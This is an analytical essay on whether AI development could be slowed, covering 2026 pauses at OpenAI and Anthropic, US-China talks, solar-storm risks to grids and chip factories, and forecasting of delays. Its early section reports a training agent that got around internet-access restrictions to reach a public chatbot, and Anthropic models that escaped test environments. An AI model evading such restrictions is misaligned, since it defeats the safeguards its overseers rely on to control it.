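On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, then restarted it on 28 August. Many projects involving its Astra model stayed on hold until they met stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra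 model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model over cyber risks.

This was a partial halt. Fortune (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't say how long the delays were. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first concluding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. If the slowdown delayed the release, it was probably by weeks.

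The slowdown also steered OpenAI's work to some extent. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI moved its safety research to the new secure systems before other projects and extended the automated monitoring of its models. The monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

A second pause followed a less serious incident. On 20 September an AI agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case, the structured argument that the work was acceptably safe, that the agent could not reach the live internet. OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run. It also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation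 of top AI models*. Inference means running an existing model.

The second pause was broader than the first but shorter. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Customers could use ChatGPT throughout. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to test the new defences. The models found more weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training.

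Outsiders could check only some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that, in a pilot review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

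Anthropic had similar trouble. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had got out of test environments. The Beijing news site 千龙网 (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again"), reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Anthropic's statement of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, put the pause in its higher-risk training environments at several weeks. This too was a partial halt, with some staff steered towards safety.

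In September Amodei went further in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported him. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the outside evaluators. The evaluators could help steer development, but the commitment did not require either company to halt anything. OpenAI resumed frontier training less than three weeks after the essay appeared.

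These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the rivalry claim, since two leading competitors stopped valuable work while others could continue. They are much weaker evidence about whether companies would halt for years. Both companies expected to resume once they had better precautions, as did the scientists who paused recombinant DNA research, and neither had to accept that a competitor might pass it for good. Each had also just suffered an embarrassing security failure, so stopping may have been in its own commercial interest.

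### Washington and Beijing

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI, but they did not agree to slow its development. After a summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese government described the dialogue more in terms of progress than danger, as the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) shows.

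In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he also said neither side should have illusions about their differences.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met again that month in China. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This rule would steer how both armed forces use the technology if they follow it. But VOA found no mention of the rule in any written statement from the talks, so there is no published definition of human involvement, and neither country has agreed to let the other check its compliance.

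The incident channel resembles the first stage of the MIRI plan, which would begin with transparency and trust-building measures and impose limits only later. But President Trump rejects the later stages, saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good", though he also said that people had to watch it and be careful. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might be unable to keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than itself. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, then called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

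Trump's opposition matters more than most leaders' would, because so much of the industry is in the United States. An American government that wanted a halt could stop many of the leading developers under its own law and then negotiate with China. If the American government is opposed, other countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but they have little power to limit how American companies train it.

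### The case against slowing down

The most common objection is that less careful rivals would catch up. When OpenAI explained its August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). If Scher and colleagues are right that the American lead over China was about six months in 2025, a two-week pause would use up a thirteenth of it and a one-year pause would erase it. So the objection is strong against a long halt by one company or country, but weak against a short one. It also applies less to an agreement with reliable inspections, though nobody has yet shown that inspectors could find every important cluster of chips.

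The MIRI plan would deliberately give up the American lead. Scher and colleagues list this among its drawbacks, along with losses for industry and investors and the risk that inspections would expose secrets. An American official who thinks the danger is small would see little reason to accept these drawbacks. As in Grace's models of an arms race, people disagree about how to respond to a rival largely because they disagree about how likely disaster is.

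A long halt would also forgo benefits. More capable AI might cure diseases or do dangerous jobs, and people who die during a halt could not benefit from it later. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a deliberately generous assumption, a one-year delay would result in 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

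Real benefits would arrive more gradually, and counting future generations would make extinction far worse, so the true threshold is probably lower. But a delay doesn't reduce the risk by itself, so even a small loss wouldn't be justified if researchers learned nothing useful about safety during the extra year. A government that wanted a halt would need to say what research it expected to be finished by the end, and the ban on more capable AI could hinder some of that research.

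Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the safety research. If this worked, a short pause might be enough. OpenAI had a team working on this but later disbanded it, and it is a major goal of one of Anthropic's teams. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to do the research might be untrustworthy, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous. They accept that the approach could work, but argue that nobody should be confident enough in it to gamble on superintelligence.

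A serious objection is that the plan would concentrate power in governments, which would track researchers, gather chips into a few facilities and inspect what companies trained. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the alternative is worse because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. That comparison depends on superintelligence arriving soon and obeying its owners. The surveillance, however, would begin as soon as the agreement took effect, and governments might be reluctant to give it up once the danger had passed.

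Finally, a halt could end in a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a compute limit held for five years while training efficiency kept tripling every year. If governments then lifted the limit and a company used the new methods with as much compute as the largest run before the halt, the result would match a run 243 times as large using the old methods. Society would go from the old models to the new ones without having seen the intermediate versions or how they went wrong. The MIRI plan would reduce the jump by restricting research, but it would let companies keep making chips, so the computing power available for the first unrestricted run would still grow.

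Governments could instead raise the limit in small steps and test the models at each step. This would work only if inspections continued as the limit rose, which is when a country would gain the most from breaking the rules.

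## How likely is a severe solar storm, and what would it do to technology?

Technological development could also stop without anyone choosing to stop it. A shock is an event outside developers' control, such as a war, a pandemic or a solar storm, that interrupts their work. Solar storms threaten computing because they can cut power to large areas. The most famous one struck in September 1859 and is named after Richard Carrington, the British astronomer who saw the flare that preceded it. A Carrington-class storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field about as strongly as the 1859 storm did.

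### From the Sun to the power grid

A solar flare is a burst of radiation that reaches the Earth in about eight minutes and can interfere with radio. A coronal mass ejection is a cloud of electrically charged gas with its own magnetic field, and it usually takes one to several days to arrive. The ejection, rather than the flare, threatens power grids. The same magnetic processes drive both, and the most powerful flares usually come with large ejections, as Herbst and Papaioannou (2025) explain in *Estimating solar radiation environment extremes*.

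Roodman (2015), in *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid*, explains how a solar eruption can lead to a blackout. He studied the subject for the American funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The ejected material can travel at up to 3,000 kilometres a second, and it may miss the Earth. If it hits, it lets far more energy into the space around the planet when its magnetic field points south, opposite to the Earth's own. Over hours or days, electric currents high above the ground grow stronger and the magnetic field at the surface fluctuates.

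A changing magnetic field induces a voltage that grows with the length of the conductor. If a storm produced 2 volts per kilometre, for example, a 300-kilometre power line would pick up 600 volts, while a 10-metre cable would pick up only 0.02 volts. Storms therefore endanger grids but not the wiring inside a building.

The current enters and leaves the line through transformers, machines the size of a garage or larger that raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it for use. Ordinary grid current reverses direction 50 or 60 times a second. Storm current changes much more slowly, so it can magnetise a transformer's core beyond its capacity. The magnetic field then spreads into the surrounding wires and creates hot spots that burn the insulation. The transformer may fail immediately or months later. A storm can also disturb the voltage across a whole grid until safety equipment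 disconnects lines and power stations, which can black out a region within seconds.

Grid operators may have little time to prepare. The main warning spacecraft are about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth. The 1859 ejection arrived in 17.6 hours, at an average of about 2,400 kilometres a second. At that speed, it would travel from the spacecraft to the Earth in about ten minutes. Astronomers would see the eruption many hours earlier, but they cannot yet reliably predict the direction of its magnetic field. A spacecraft closer to the Sun would give a longer warning. *First observations of a geomagnetic superstorm with a sub-L1 monitor* (2024) describes the first severe storm observed this way.

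### What past storms did

Scientists commonly measure a storm's strength by how much it weakens Earth's magnetic field near the equator, averaged over an hour and several observatories. The unit is the nanotesla (nT), and a larger number here means a stronger storm.

During the solar storm of 1859, telegraph wires failed across Europe and North America and some caught fire, according to Physics Today's *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (2026). Some telegraph stations were out of use for hours. *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña, Serra and colleagues, 2019) reports no evidence that the disruption affected the economy. This gives little reassurance about a similar storm today, because hardly anything besides the telegraph depended on long wires in 1859.

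The storm of March 1989 reached 589 nT on the standard index, the highest value since the index began in 1957. In Quebec it cut off a large group of hydroelectric dams from the rest of the grid. The resulting surge damaged two big transformers, and six million people lost power. Most of the supply was back after nine hours. *Review of the August 1972 and March 1989 Space Weather Events* (2024) notes that the storm lasted more than 23 hours and raises the question of whether its total energy was greater than that of the 1859 storm, although its peak was weaker.

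In May 2024 a series of solar ejections produced the strongest storm in about 20 years, at roughly 400 nT. People saw auroras as far south as 21°N (Bor, Oughton and colleagues, *C-SWIM*, 2026). In the middle of the planting season, some American farmers lost the precise satellite positioning that guides their tractors, but no major power grid collapsed. Modern grids can evidently cope with a storm about half as strong as the one in 1859, but nobody has seen how they would cope with one as strong as the 1859 storm.

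### How strong was the 1859 storm?

The magnetic disturbance in 1859 was too large and fast for the automatic instruments at some observatories, so estimates of its strength rely on readings that staff in Bombay took by eye. An early estimate of 1,760 nT used momentary readings. Later researchers used hourly averages, as the index of storm strength requires, and got about half that.

Even the lower figure depends heavily on a single reading. Love, Rigler and colleagues (2024), in *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm*, estimate the storm's intensity at 964 nT with the most extreme reading and 866 nT without it. The Bombay staff took that reading after an unexplained gap in their measurements. About one in a million storms of the same overall strength should produce such an extreme local value, so either unusual currents were flowing above Bombay or somebody made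 a mistake.

Two later storms may have been about as strong as the 1859 storm. Hayakawa, Cliver and colleagues (2023), in *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February*, estimate at least 834 nT for the 1872 storm, which produced auroras directly over Shanghai. They also cite an estimate of 907 ± 132 nT for a storm in May 1921. These figures come from few observatories.

A lower estimate of the Carrington storm's strength would be bad news. The storm's effects on the telegraph are documented, so a lower estimate would mean that weaker, more common storms can cause the same disruption. Love and colleagues calculate that storms of 964 nT or more occur once every 1,003 years on average, while storms of 866 nT or more occur once every 445 years.

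### Why the estimates disagree

In *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012), the physicist Pete Riley put the chance of another Carrington-class storm at about 12% a decade. *Wired* reported this under the headline "1 in 8 Chance of Catastrophic Solar Megastorm by 2020", which Roodman quotes in an article for Coefficient Giving. Most later estimates are lower. Sandra Chapman and colleagues (2020) used magnetic records going back to 1868 to estimate a chance of 0.7% a year, or about 7% a decade if each year is independent. In *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"* (2017), Roodman estimated 0.70% a decade, a tenth of Chapman's figure.

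| Estimate | Chance per decade | 95% interval | Storm records used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley (2012) | 12% | – | Mainly since 1957 |
| Chapman and colleagues (2020) | 7% | – | Since 1868 |
| Love and colleagues | 1.0% or 2.2%, depending on the strength of the 1859 storm | – | 1902–2019 |
| Moriña and colleagues | 0.92% | 0.46–1.88% | 1957–2017 |
| Roodman | 0.70% | 0–11.6% | Since 1957 |

Estimating the chance of an 850 nT storm is difficult mainly because the standard index contains no storm above 589 nT. Researchers must assume how quickly storms become rarer beyond that range. Riley assumed a power law, in which each doubling in strength makes storms rarer by the same factor. Roodman found a better fit with an exponential curve, in which each 100 nT increase in strength makes storms rarer by the same factor.

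To illustrate how much this matters, we can draw both curves through two points. The first is Roodman's count of about 65 storms per decade above 100 nT, and the second is an assumed rate of one storm in six decades reaching 589 nT.

| Storm strength | Chance per decade, power law | Chance per decade, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 589 nT or more | 15% | 15% |
| 850 nT or more | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 1,100 nT or more | 2.0% | 0.03% |

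The curves agree on the strongest storm in the record but differ sevenfold at Carrington strength and about sixtyfold at 1,100 nT.

Moriña and colleagues tested both shapes and also found that the exponential fitted the measured storms much better. Riley and Jeffrey Love later considered a lognormal curve as well as a power law in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*. The modern record alone therefore gives good reason to think 12% is too high.

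But that record contains very few large storms, and standard statistical methods can be overconfident with so little data. Roodman's first estimate, in 2015, was 0.33% a decade, with an interval of 0 to 4%. He then tested several methods on millions of artificial records and found that, for most of the methods, the 95% intervals contained the right answer only 85–90% of the time. The method that performed best raised the upper end of his interval to 11.6%, almost as high as Riley's estimate.

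Moriña and colleagues report a much narrower interval from nearly the same data. They accounted for storms coming in clusters, which earlier studies had ignored. But they also analysed the same storms at many strength thresholds, so a single large storm counts repeatedly, which may make the result look more certain than it is.

The older storms are a reason to doubt the lowest estimates. If the storms of 1872 and 1921 were both of Carrington class, there have been two such storms in the 167 years since 1859, which implies a chance of about 11% a decade. This count excludes the 1859 storm because it prompted the question. If the true chance were 0.7% a decade, the probability of seeing two or more in that time would be only about 0.6%. However, both storms might have been slightly too weak to count, and two events are a poor basis for any rate. Taken together, the evidence reasonably supports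 a chance between 1% and 10% a decade, and a more precise figure would be hard to defend.

### Could a storm be much worse than 1859?

*A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) analyses storms from 1957 to 2014 and finds an upper limit of about 851 nT, which would make the 1859 storm roughly the worst case. But the margin of error is wide, and both of Love and colleagues' central estimates for the 1859 storm are above the limit.

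Physicists had another reason to expect a limit, because the Earth's response seemed to level off when the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun, became very strong. In July 2026 Nithin Sivadas of NASA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that measurement error could explain this, an argument that first appeared in the preprint *Uncertainty in solar wind forcing explains polar cap potential saturation* (2022). The solar wind changes between the warning spacecraft and the Earth, so the highest readings tend to exceed what arrives, and the Earth's response to them looks too weak. When Sivadas and colleagues corrected for the error using spacecraft nearer the Earth, the levelling-off disappeared.

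If the most extreme solar wind arrived at full strength, the storm could be nearly twice as intense as scientists had expected. The UAF Geophysical Institute's *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought* explains that this matters to engineers because safety standards often rely on estimates of the worst storm in 100 years. Sarah Vines of the Southwest Research Institute told Physics Today that more work is needed and that the older physical explanations may still be partly right.

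The probabilities in the first table come from magnetic disturbances that observatories measured on the ground. The finding doesn't change those measurements, so it doesn't make severe storms twice as likely. It does affect scenarios that calculate the Earth's response from the solar wind, such as those for the ejection that missed the Earth in July 2012. Hayakawa and colleagues cite research suggesting that this ejection could have caused a stronger storm than the one in 1859 if it had hit at the right time of day and year.

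### Radiation storms in tree rings

Solar eruptions can also accelerate particles, mostly protons, to nearly the speed of light. When these particles reach the atmosphere, they create rare forms of carbon, beryllium and chlorine, which tree rings and polar ice preserve. Herbst and Papaioannou list four confirmed extreme events, in 7176 BCE, 660 BCE, 774/775 CE and 993/994 CE. All were far larger than any particle event since measurements began in the 1950s. Four events in about 9,200 years is a chance of about 0.4% per decade, though researchers may find others.

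These events may not have coincided with great magnetic storms. Mekhaldi, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *36Cl concentrations from polar ice cores set new constraints*, found no trace of the 1859 eruption in ice from Greenland and Antarctica. They conclude that the eruption sent Earth at most about three times as many particles as the August 1972 event, the largest of the space age by their measure, and about a tenth as many as the 774/775 event. Only ten of the 31 largest magnetic storms since 1957 came within five days of a severe particle event. The tree-ring record therefore cannot show how often Carrington-class storms occur.

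Particles are a greater danger to satellites than to power grids. Bor and colleagues estimate that a once-in-a-century particle event would put about 100 of 10,650 American satellites at critical risk and destroy about $5.2 billion of equipment on average. The economy would lose between $70 million and $1.3 billion a day. GPS would keep working in two of their three scenarios. They consider only the accumulated dose of radiation, so more satellites might fail than they predict. An event like the one in 774/775 would also be much larger.

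### Destroyed transformers or a quick restart?

The most alarming damage estimates come from the US National Research Council and the insurer Lloyd's. The Council thought a storm like that of 1859 could cause damage that would cost more than $1 trillion and take a decade to repair. BBVA OpenMind gives Lloyd's figures as up to $2.5 trillion, with the American grid affected for up to two years.

A blackout could last that long if the storm destroyed hundreds of large transformers. Manufacturers build these to order, and utilities keep few spares. In 2011 a new one took 5 to 12 months to arrive from an American factory and 6 to 16 months from abroad, and waits have grown since. With hundreds of orders at once, the backlog could last for years. Meanwhile water treatment, pipelines, hospitals and the cooling systems for spent nuclear fuel would lose power.

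The more optimistic view is that a grid would collapse before the storm could destroy much of it. Safety equipment disconnects transformers when the current becomes too distorted, which causes a blackout but protects the transformers. This is largely what happened in Quebec. In 2015, Roodman put the chance of a catastrophe at well under 1% a decade. He reasoned that the 1859 storm was less than twice as strong as recent ones, and doubted that doubling a storm's strength could raise the number of destroyed transformers from a handful to hundreds. He allowed that it might if damage rises steeply beyond some threshold.

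Some damage is slow and easy to miss. After the storms of late 2003, eight transformers began to deteriorate in South Africa, far from the regions where storms are usually strongest, and failed months later. Currents too weak to trigger the safety equipment may have caused this. Storms may therefore destroy more transformers than utilities realise, but failures spread over months would give manufacturers more time to replace them.

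Recovery also depends on how large an area the most violent magnetic changes cover. Neighbouring regions can send electricity and spare transformers if the changes are limited to a few small areas, but there may be no unaffected region close enough to help if they cover a continent.

The huge cost estimates depend mainly on how long the power stays off. Bor and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that extreme space weather could cost $4–7 billion a day across power, satellites, GPS and aviation. At that rate, losses would reach $1 trillion in five to eight months, although a total blackout would cost far more per day. The record suggests outages of hours or days, but no modern grid has been through a Carrington-class storm, and there is little public research on how large transformers behave under realistic storm currents. Testing transformers under those currents could settle much of the dispute.

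### What would have to fail for development to stop?

A storm would not directly damage the chips in a data centre, because the cables inside are far too short to pick up damaging currents. Large data centres also have backup generators, typically with enough fuel for a day or more. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can resume after a power cut. A blackout of a few hours would therefore cause little disruption, but one lasting several weeks would stop the affected sites unless fuel deliveries continued.

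Chip factories are more fragile. Making an advanced chip takes months, and a sudden loss of power can ruin the chips in progress. When a winter storm in Texas shut down Samsung's Austin factory in February 2021, the factory took more than a month to return to near-normal production. A factory could therefore lose many weeks of output even if engineers repaired the grid within days.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and is at relatively low risk from solar storms. Storms are usually strongest at high latitudes, such as in Scandinavia, Canada and the northern United States, and Taiwan is too small to have very long power lines. It isn't completely safe, since storms caused auroras over Shanghai in 1872 and have damaged transformers in South Africa. Its factories also rely on machines from the Netherlands and materials from several other countries, so a long blackout in Europe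 would eventually affect them.

A solar storm would halt frontier AI worldwide only if it cut power for months to the main data centres in both the United States and China, and companies could not move the work elsewhere. If it disabled only the chip factories, developers could keep using the chips they already had. Research would slow without large experiments, but some could continue on small computers. Published methods and copies of existing models would survive in many places, so work could restart when the power returned.

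A delay is more plausible than a halt, and it could happen even if most existing data centres kept running, because new ones also need large transformers. If a storm destroyed a hundred transformers, governments would probably use the replacements to restore power to hospitals, waterworks and homes first, and new data centres might wait a year or more.

The chance of a halt is therefore much smaller than the chance of a storm, because a Carrington-class storm would also have to cause months of blackouts in all the main regions, and those blackouts would have to stop development everywhere. If, for illustration, the chance of the storm is 5% a decade, the chance that it causes such blackouts is 5%, and the chance that they stop development is 50%, multiplying the three gives a 0.125% chance of a halt per decade, or 1 in 800. Using Riley's 12% for the storm would raise the result to 0.3%, and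 using Roodman's 0.70% would lower it to about 0.02%. The figures for blackouts and for stopping development are guesses, because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate them.

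## How much should unlikely disruptions change a technology forecast?

A 1-in-800 chance of a halt makes almost no difference to a forecast. Wars, pandemics and depressions are far more common than catastrophic solar storms, so they could matter more. Something might always stop a technology, so raising that possibility in response to a forecast, as people often do, tells us little without an estimate of how likely the interruption is and how long it would last.

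### The cost of a delay

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a technology arrives within *t* years if no shock occurs. Let *q* be the chance of an early shock, and *d* the number of years of progress it would cost. If the shock doesn't happen, the original forecast stands. If it does, the technology is only as likely to arrive by year *t* as it otherwise would have been by year *t* − *d*. The chance that it arrives by year *t* is therefore:

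(1 − *q*)*F*(*t*) + *qF*(*t* − *d*)

Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of arriving within five years and a 60% chance within ten, and that a shock would delay it by five years. A 1% chance of the shock lowers the ten-year forecast from 60% to 59.7%, while a 40% chance lowers it to 48%.

The forecast falls by *q* × [*F*(*t*) − *F*(*t* − *d*)]. The bracketed term is the chance that the technology would have arrived in the last *d* years before the deadline, which can't be more than *F*(*t*). So a shock with a 1% chance of happening lowers a 60% forecast by at most 0.6 percentage points, even if it would stop development permanently.

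The next table extends the illustration by assuming that the chance of arrival grows by 6 points every year.

| Chance of a shock | One-year delay | Five-year delay | Delay of ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.9% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| 10% | 59.4% | 57% | 54% |
| 40% | 57.6% | 48% | 36% |

The same delay lowers a forecast more when the technology would otherwise have arrived just before the deadline. If the chance of arrival within five years were 55% instead of 30%, a 40% chance of a five-year delay would lower the ten-year forecast from 60% to 58%. If it were 5%, the forecast would fall to 38%.

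Nobody knows in advance how long a delay will last, and using the average can give the wrong answer. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of arriving by year ten without a shock, and a shock is equally likely to cause no delay or a 20-year delay. Using the average delay of ten years would imply no chance of arrival by year ten if the shock occurred. The correct chance is 30%, because half the time the shock causes no delay and the chance stays at 60%.

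Forecasters can also count the same shock twice. A trend that began in 1950 already includes the effects of several wars, recessions and pandemics, so if *F* extends that trend, it is not a forecast without shocks. Only shocks that are worse or more frequent than those in the record should lower *F* further.

### An attempt to price disruptions

The fullest attempt to estimate the likelihood of disruptions is an essay by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is Less Than 1% Likely*. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to go right by 2043, five of which concern disruptions, and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had gone right.

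| Possible cause of delay | Chance that it does not delay AGI past 2043 |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 38% chance of avoiding all five disruptions. The list includes both shocks and choices. Regulation is a deliberate decision, and AI itself would probably cause a delay by giving people a reason to hold back. The chance of avoiding both of those is 63%, and the chance of avoiding war, pandemic and depression is 60%.

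A government deciding whether to regulate AI shouldn't treat its own decision as a hazard to forecast. It needs to know what would happen if it did nothing, and only the 60% is relevant to that.

The essay's low forecast comes mainly from its five technical steps, which have a combined chance of only about 1.1%. The disruptions reduce this to 0.4%. Leaving out the two deliberate ones would raise the result to 0.6%.

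Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 70% for war implies a 30% chance that war delays AGI past 2043, not a 30% chance that a war breaks out. They expected that most wars would not delay it that long. The 30% is high partly because they thought that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would arrive only just before the deadline, leaving little time to absorb a delay.

The 70% figure is hard to justify without that assumption. If AGI would only just meet the deadline, any serious war would make it late, so a 30% chance of such a war would produce the figure. In the first illustration above, a five-year delay removes only half the chance of meeting the deadline, so the chance of a serious war would have to be 60% to have the same effect.

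### Does it make sense to multiply the steps?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to the method in an exchange with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. He argued that many of their steps are not really necessary, because success in one can make up for failure in another. For example, better algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need.

He compared this to adding up five random numbers. If each number has a 50% chance of being above its average, the chance that all five are is only about 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%. Anyone who needs only a high total will badly underestimate the odds by requiring every number to be high.

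Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had not multiplied independent probabilities. Each estimate assumed that the previous steps had succeeded, so the later ones were higher than they would have been alone. Christiano rightly said that this did not answer his objection. Conditional probabilities account for steps that affect each other, but they don't help if a step was unnecessary. He conceded that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered software much better than the brain's when they estimated costs.

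Multiplying the probabilities is easier to defend for shocks, because avoiding a pandemic does not make up for a war. Each estimate is also the chance that a shock delays AGI past 2043, so AGI can arrive by then only if no shock causes such a delay. But multiplying can make the outlook too optimistic. A war and a depression might each delay AGI by two years and together push it past the deadline, even if neither would do so alone.

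The estimates still depend on what else is happening. The high figure for war is based largely on Taiwan's role in making chips. But the essay's fifth technical step is an enormous expansion of chip production, which would probably lead other countries to make many more of the chips. When a reader pointed this out, one of the essay's co-authors accepted that the figure might be too high because it was based on where factories are today.

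The same reader noticed that the essay counts only surprises that slow AI down. An international race, a scientific breakthrough by an early AGI or a flood of investment could speed it up. If each of these had a 5% chance of bringing AGI before 2043 when it would otherwise have come later, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. The 5% is arbitrary, and such events are less likely to make up a delay of decades than a short one. But even 1% each would raise the forecast about eightfold. The co-author agreed that including such events was reasonable.

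The delay formula can also include surprises that speed up the technology. If there is a probability *r* that a surprise brings the technology forward by *s* years, the forecast rises by *r* × [*F*(*t* + *s*) − *F*(*t*)]. For example, if the chance of arrival is 60% within ten years and 75% within 15, a 10% chance of a five-year speedup adds 1.5 percentage points to the ten-year forecast. That is half the reduction from a 10% chance of a five-year delay.

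### Technical premises that have aged badly

Progress since 2023 has weakened some of the essay's technical premises. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance that developers would find a way to train AGI quickly enough. They feared that AI would have to learn many jobs by acting in the real world and waiting for the results, which adding chips could not speed up. One of them struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by teaching children through trial and error.

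Reinforcement learning, the kind of training they had in mind, has since become routine in building frontier models. It works well for tasks such as programming, where a computer can score thousands of attempts at once. Their doubts are still reasonable for physical work. They noted that driverless cars had learned more slowly than teenagers despite massive investment. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only after years of testing on real roads.

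The most pessimistic step was a 16% chance that AGI would cost less than $25 for each hour of human work it replaced. That figure relied partly on estimates of how much computation a brain does. Christiano took the paper's numbers to imply 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, which would require 100,000 to a million Nvidia H100 chips.

Even if OpenAI's Astra needed 100 such chips for the hacking OpenAI has described, which would be a lot for running one copy of a model, that would be at most a thousandth of the brain estimate. Some highly skilled work therefore needs far less computation than the comparison with brains suggests. This doesn't mean AI can do nearly all human work with so little computation, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders always expected early systems to be much better at some tasks than others.

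Both sides thought they mainly disagreed about how much AI would speed up its own development. Christiano's view would predict the heavy use of AI agents at OpenAI, but that use doesn't settle the question. Recent progress in software is less informative about two of the other steps, cheap robots and a huge increase in the supply of chips and electricity.

### What past shocks did to innovation

The Great Depression is the most surprising case. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economist Alexander Field argued that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. He measured this by multifactor productivity, meaning growth in output that extra labour and capital can't explain. Past Speaks' *Alexander J. Field on the 1930s* (2011) quotes his finding that the economy produced almost 40% more in 1941 than in 1929,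 with virtually no increase in hours worked or private capital. That is growth of about 2.8% a year from better technology and organisation.

In estimates by Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, described in Marginal Revolution's *What was 19th and early 20th century TFP?* (2016), the 1930s did not have the century's fastest productivity growth. These estimates cover individual industries and take better account of the quality of labour than earlier ones did, because some growth that looks like technical progress comes from workers becoming more skilled. Field repeated his claim that the 1930s did have the fastest growth in *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026).

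The two sides disagree about whether the 1930s ranked first, but neither claims that innovation stopped. But productivity rises when businesses adopt new technology, which can happen years after its invention, so the figures can't rule out that the Depression delayed some inventions that would have raised productivity later.

The Second World War moved effort from some technologies to others. It sped up the development of the atomic bomb and the mass production of penicillin, but delayed television. The BBC closed its television service in September 1939 and didn't reopen it until June 1946. Wilson Quarterly's *The Depression's Bright Side* reports that about as many American industries had poor productivity growth during the war as had excellent growth.

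The COVID-19 pandemic also had mixed effects. Laboratories closed, and a chip shortage delayed production of cars and other goods as economies reopened. But drug companies developed vaccines in under a year, and AI research continued because programmers could work from home and data centres kept running. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessor, in May 2020, when much of the world was under lockdown.

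Each of these shocks left most of the world's research capacity intact, or at least the leading country's. Enemy bombers could not reach American factories in the 1940s. The cases are good evidence that a severe recession or a pandemic like COVID-19 would not stop a technology that powerful organisations wanted, but they are much weaker evidence about a shock that destroyed the equipment the technology needs.

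### A war over Taiwan

A conflict over Taiwan is the most likely shock of that kind for AI. American officials think China is unlikely to invade before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Anti-corruption campaigns have set back the Chinese military, and Beijing hopes for a more favourable government after Taiwan's election in 2028. The officials think the risk could grow if the pro-independence party wins again.

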